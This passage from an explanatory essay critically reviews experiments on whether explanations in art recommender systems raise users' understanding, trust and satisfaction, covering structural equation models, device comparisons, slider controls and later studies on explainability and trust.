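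Carry-over could affect trust as well. Someone who has just seen well-matched paintings, each with three similar images, may judge the chart more harshly than someone who sees the chart first. Dominguez and colleagues found no significant difference between answers in the first and second halves of the session, which makes general fatigue or practice an unlikely explanation. To rule out carry-over, they would also have needed to check whether the order mattered more for one recommender than for the other.

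The group could have isolated the chart's effect on trust by keeping the attractiveness features for everyone and showing half the people one similar painting and the other half the same painting with the chart.

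## How understanding, trust and satisfaction are connected

In the first experiment, explanations raised perceived understanding but did not significantly change trust. Group averages can't show whether the people who felt they understood the recommendations also trusted them, or whether either feeling made people more satisfied. To examine this, Dominguez and colleagues fitted a structural equation model to the same answers in their 2019 paper, and another to data from a second experiment in the 2020 article. The two publications differ on whether understanding produces trust or trust produces understanding.

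### How the models work

A structural equation model is a set of equations that software estimates together. The researcher first decides which variables affect which, usually by drawing arrows between them. The software then finds the strength of each arrow that best reproduces the correlations in the data. In simplified form, the part of the 2019 model that concerns trust looks like this:

trust = a × understanding + b × effort + error

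satisfaction = c × trust + d × understanding + other influences + error

The letters a to d stand for the strengths that the software estimates. Understanding can affect satisfaction directly, with strength d, or through trust, with strength a × c. The directions of the arrows are assumptions that the software doesn't test.

Dominguez and colleagues decided which arrows to draw using a scheme that Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues devised for evaluating recommenders. It separates a system's algorithm and interface from people's perceptions of the system, such as whether they feel they understand it. These perceptions then shape people's experience, such as their satisfaction, and their behavior, such as how long they stay. Personal characteristics like expertise and the situation in which people use the system can also matter.

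The researchers measured satisfaction with three statements, on liking the interface, wanting to use the system again and wanting to suggest it to colleagues.

### The 2019 model

In this model, explanations and the more accurate recommender both increased understanding, which in turn increased trust and satisfaction. Neither the interface nor the recommender had a direct effect on trust, which Dominguez and colleagues think "could mean that users only trust something they understand". People who found the task an effort reported less understanding and trust. Explanations also made people spend more time, and those who spent more time were more satisfied.

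The model accounts for 26% of the variation in trust and 70% of the variation in satisfaction. The other 74% of the variation in trust comes from things outside the model, including chance variation in how people answer a single question.

Trust affected satisfaction almost three times as strongly as understanding did. This appears to compare only the direct effects of trust (c) and understanding (d), which leaves out understanding's indirect effect through trust. If understanding's effect on trust (a) were 0.5 and c were 3d, the total effect of understanding would be d + 0.5 × 3d = 2.5d, not far below the 3d for trust.

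The link between trust and satisfaction may also be strong because the statements used to measure them are so similar. Someone who would use a recommender again and suggest it to colleagues will probably also agree that they trusted its recommendations. In the 2020 article, Dominguez and colleagues considered the trust statement as a fourth part of the satisfaction measure, removed it, and then treated trust as a cause of satisfaction.

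They also removed the statement about relevance, which appears nowhere else in the model. This is a serious gap because they blame poor relevance for the low trust in the chart group. People who get paintings they like may say that they understood the choice and trusted it, without either answer influencing the other. The model includes people's ratings of the paintings, but the researchers describe no path from ratings to understanding or trust.

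The model also fits the group averages poorly in one case. With the attractiveness features, both explanations raised understanding by about 20 points but did not raise trust. If explanations affected trust only by increasing understanding, trust should have risen too. The explanations may also have lowered trust in some other way that the experiment was too small to detect, or understanding and trust may be correlated mainly because both depend on relevance.

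Statisticians often judge such models by the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 when the model's predicted correlations differ from the observed ones by no more than chance would produce. The 2019 model has an RMSEA of 0.043, below the researchers' threshold of 0.05 for a good fit. A good fit means that the data are compatible with the arrows, but it doesn't prove that the arrows are right.

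The published fit statistics are consistent with one another only if the sample size is 242, so the analysis evidently counted each participant's two questionnaires as separate observations. Two questionnaires from one person tend to be alike. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, their tests overstate the statistical significance of the results, and neither paper mentions an adjustment.

### The second experiment

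The 2020 article adds an experiment comparing phones with desktop computers, and explanations that stayed on screen with ones that people could open and close. Of 202 participants, 177 passed the attention checks. Dominguez and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one type of explanation but don't describe random assignment for the device. Participants signed up through one of two task listings, presumably one per device, so phone users may have differed from desktop users to begin with.

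Everyone used the same new recommender. It runs each painting through ResNet, the network the group also used in CuratorNet, and condenses the output to a list of 128 numbers. It then averages the lists for the paintings a person has liked and turns the average into one list that represents their taste. The program picks ten of the 100 paintings that best match this list, choosing ones that closely resemble individual liked paintings and are spread across visually different groups.

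The explanation showed the liked painting most similar to the recommended one. That similarity influenced the final choice of ten, but it explains little about how the program chose the 100 candidates. Like CuratorNet, the program merges a person's likes before choosing candidates.

Every group received explanations, so this experiment can't show whether explanations raise trust. The table gives people's average agreement with five statements, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the ten recommended paintings they liked.

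| Explanation | Device | Understanding | Relevance | Trust | Explanations made sense | Used explanations to decide | Paintings liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | Phone | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 71.2 | 47.1 | 72% |
| Optional | Desktop | 82.2 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 72.0 | 48.5 | 63% |
| Always shown | Phone | 82.7 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 64% |
| Always shown | Desktop | 84.5 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 52.6 | 60% |

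Dominguez and colleagues predicted that people would have a better experience if they could choose whether to see explanations. Having this choice had no significant effect on any variable in the model. Average trust was between 77 and 80 in all four groups.

The largest difference was in whether people agreed that the explanations made sense. Agreement was 12.5 points higher on phones and 8.7 points higher on desktops when explanations stayed on screen than when they were optional. Some people in the optional groups may never have opened an explanation. The article doesn't report how many did, a gap it shares with the Rijksmuseum experiment by Cramer and colleagues.

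In their conclusion, Dominguez and colleagues give weight to one non-significant result, that people rated the paintings lower when they couldn't hide the explanations. They argue that the effect is large and that the model fits relatively well. But a good fit doesn't make an uncertain estimate more certain, and earlier in the article they call the fit "mediocre", with an RMSEA of 0.076, above their own limit of 0.05.

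The device made more difference. People took about 60% longer to pick their initial favorites on a desktop, probably because a large screen lets them compare many paintings at once. Those who took longer gave the recommendations lower ratings. On average, people on phones felt more hurried and more insecure than people on desktops, which contradicts Dominguez and colleagues' conclusion that phones reduce stress.

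### A stronger form of control

The sliders in *ArtEx* give people more control than a button that hides an explanation, because moving a slider changes which paintings the software recommends, while the button leaves the recommendations unchanged. In that study, 39 people had no sliders, 52 had two and 60 had six. Each person put together a collection of ten paintings.

The three randomly assigned groups did not differ significantly in how many paintings they looked up, rated or collected. The researchers found an advantage only when they grouped the people with sliders by how many times they moved them. Those who moved the sliders more than five times rated 51 paintings on average, while those who moved them once or not at all rated 97. The heavy users also gave five stars to a larger share of the paintings they rated (31.7% against 20.6%).

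The researchers suggest that the sliders brought up appealing paintings from far down the ranking, while other people had to remove poor suggestions by rating them one by one. That is plausible, but people chose how much to use the sliders, and those who knew what they wanted may have both used them more and needed fewer ratings. The evidence that sliders improve recommendations therefore comes from people who chose to use them, and adding sliders for everyone may help much less. The questionnaire also covered trust in the sliders, but the paper doesn't report those results.

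### Does understanding come first, or trust?

In the first experiment's model, trust affected satisfaction almost three times as strongly as understanding did. In the second, it was ten times as strong. The increase could reflect a weaker effect of understanding rather than a stronger effect of trust.

The researchers also changed their account of where trust comes from. In the 2019 model, understanding produces trust. When discussing the second experiment, Dominguez and colleagues instead write that users' trust "as a situational characteristic" influenced their understanding, and they later refer to "inherent trust". On this view, some people are more ready to trust a recommender from the start, and they find its choices easier to understand.

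The two accounts lead to different advice. If understanding produces trust, a gallery can earn trust by explaining its recommendations better. If trust comes first, better explanations may do little to increase it, and the gallery would have to rely on something else, such as its reputation.

The statement "I trusted the recommendations made" is a poor measure of inherent trust because people rated it after seeing the recommendations. In the first experiment, the same people trusted one recommender more than the other, which a fixed tendency to trust can't explain. In the second, people who felt hurried reported less trust. So their ratings depended at least partly on what happened during the session.

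Neither model can show whether understanding raises trust or trust raises understanding. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, a model with either direction will reproduce that number exactly. With more variables, one direction may fit slightly better, but that helps only if the model's other causal arrows are right. Timing doesn't help either, because participants answered both questions in the same questionnaire.

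Random assignment shows that explanations make people report more understanding. It doesn't show whether understanding leads to trust or the reverse, because people weren't randomly assigned to either. An experiment could test the reverse by changing trust alone, for instance by telling half the participants that the gallery's curators had approved the recommender. If those participants reported more understanding of the same recommendations, that would show that trust can increase reported understanding.

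Dominguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single session is a limitation. They cite a study by Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf in which trust fell over time among people who got no explanations and rose among those who did. A change like that would not show up in one short session. They also point out that they based their recommenders and predictions on purchases, while participants only clicked to say what they liked. They plan to ask future participants whether they would buy the recommended paintings.

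### Evidence since 2020

Parra's group, HAIVis, has since turned to explanation in medicine and how to evaluate explanations. Its project plan, *Harnessing Information Visualization and Interactivity to Develop Interfaces for Explainable AI*, argues that work on explanation has concentrated on algorithms and neglected whether people can use the results. The group proposed studies with physicians who screen research papers or try to predict which patients will return to hospital. Katrien Verbert of KU Leuven joined as a collaborator and Donoso-Guzmán as a doctoral student.

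In a 2022 talk, *From User Control and Explainability in Recommendation Interfaces to Visual XAI*, Parra argued that research on recommender interfaces could inspire new ways of explaining AI visually. HAIVis' *Publications* lists two later papers on evaluation by Donoso-Guzmán, Parra, Verbert and others. The 2023 paper proposes a framework for human-centered evaluation of explanations, and the 2025 paper reviews user-centered evaluations in healthcare.

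Outside Parra's work, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Squaring it gives 0.04, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis treat explainability as the cause, but neither a pooled correlation nor the art models can establish the direction of causation. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce, so the average may not hold for paintings.

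An effect of this size would be easy to miss. If trust had the same correlation of 0.2 with receiving explanations, average trust would differ by about 0.4 standard deviations between people with and without them, roughly half the smallest difference the Rijksmuseum experiment could reliably detect.

Two recent experiments outside art did find an effect on trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations for Bayesian optimization, a method in which software suggests which settings to try next. Explanations given as rules, visuals or ordinary language all raised scores on a trust questionnaire significantly above the baseline. Rules led to significant gains on five of the questionnaire's six parts, visuals on three and language on one, but these counts don't show that one format works better than another.

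The other experiment deals more directly with how trust arises. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts explaining an AI system's predictions about matters such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone judged the charts with and without an explanatory text by a language model. With the text, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5, both statistically significant gains.

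On a 0-to-100 scale, that gain in trust would be about 6.5 points, similar to the increases that Parra's group found with neural recommendations but could not distinguish from chance. Truss and colleagues could detect a gain this size because they compared each person's two sets of answers.

Truss and colleagues attribute 0.24 of the 0.26-point gain in trust to greater understanding. Their result agrees with the 2019 art model but has the same weakness. They measured each feeling with a single statement and, as they acknowledge, did not vary understanding on its own.

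The texts could also have raised trust by reporting improvements in accuracy. The researchers instructed the language model to mention any that the original studies had found. The text about circuit boards, for example, reported that the charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Someone who reads that may trust the system more without understanding it any better.
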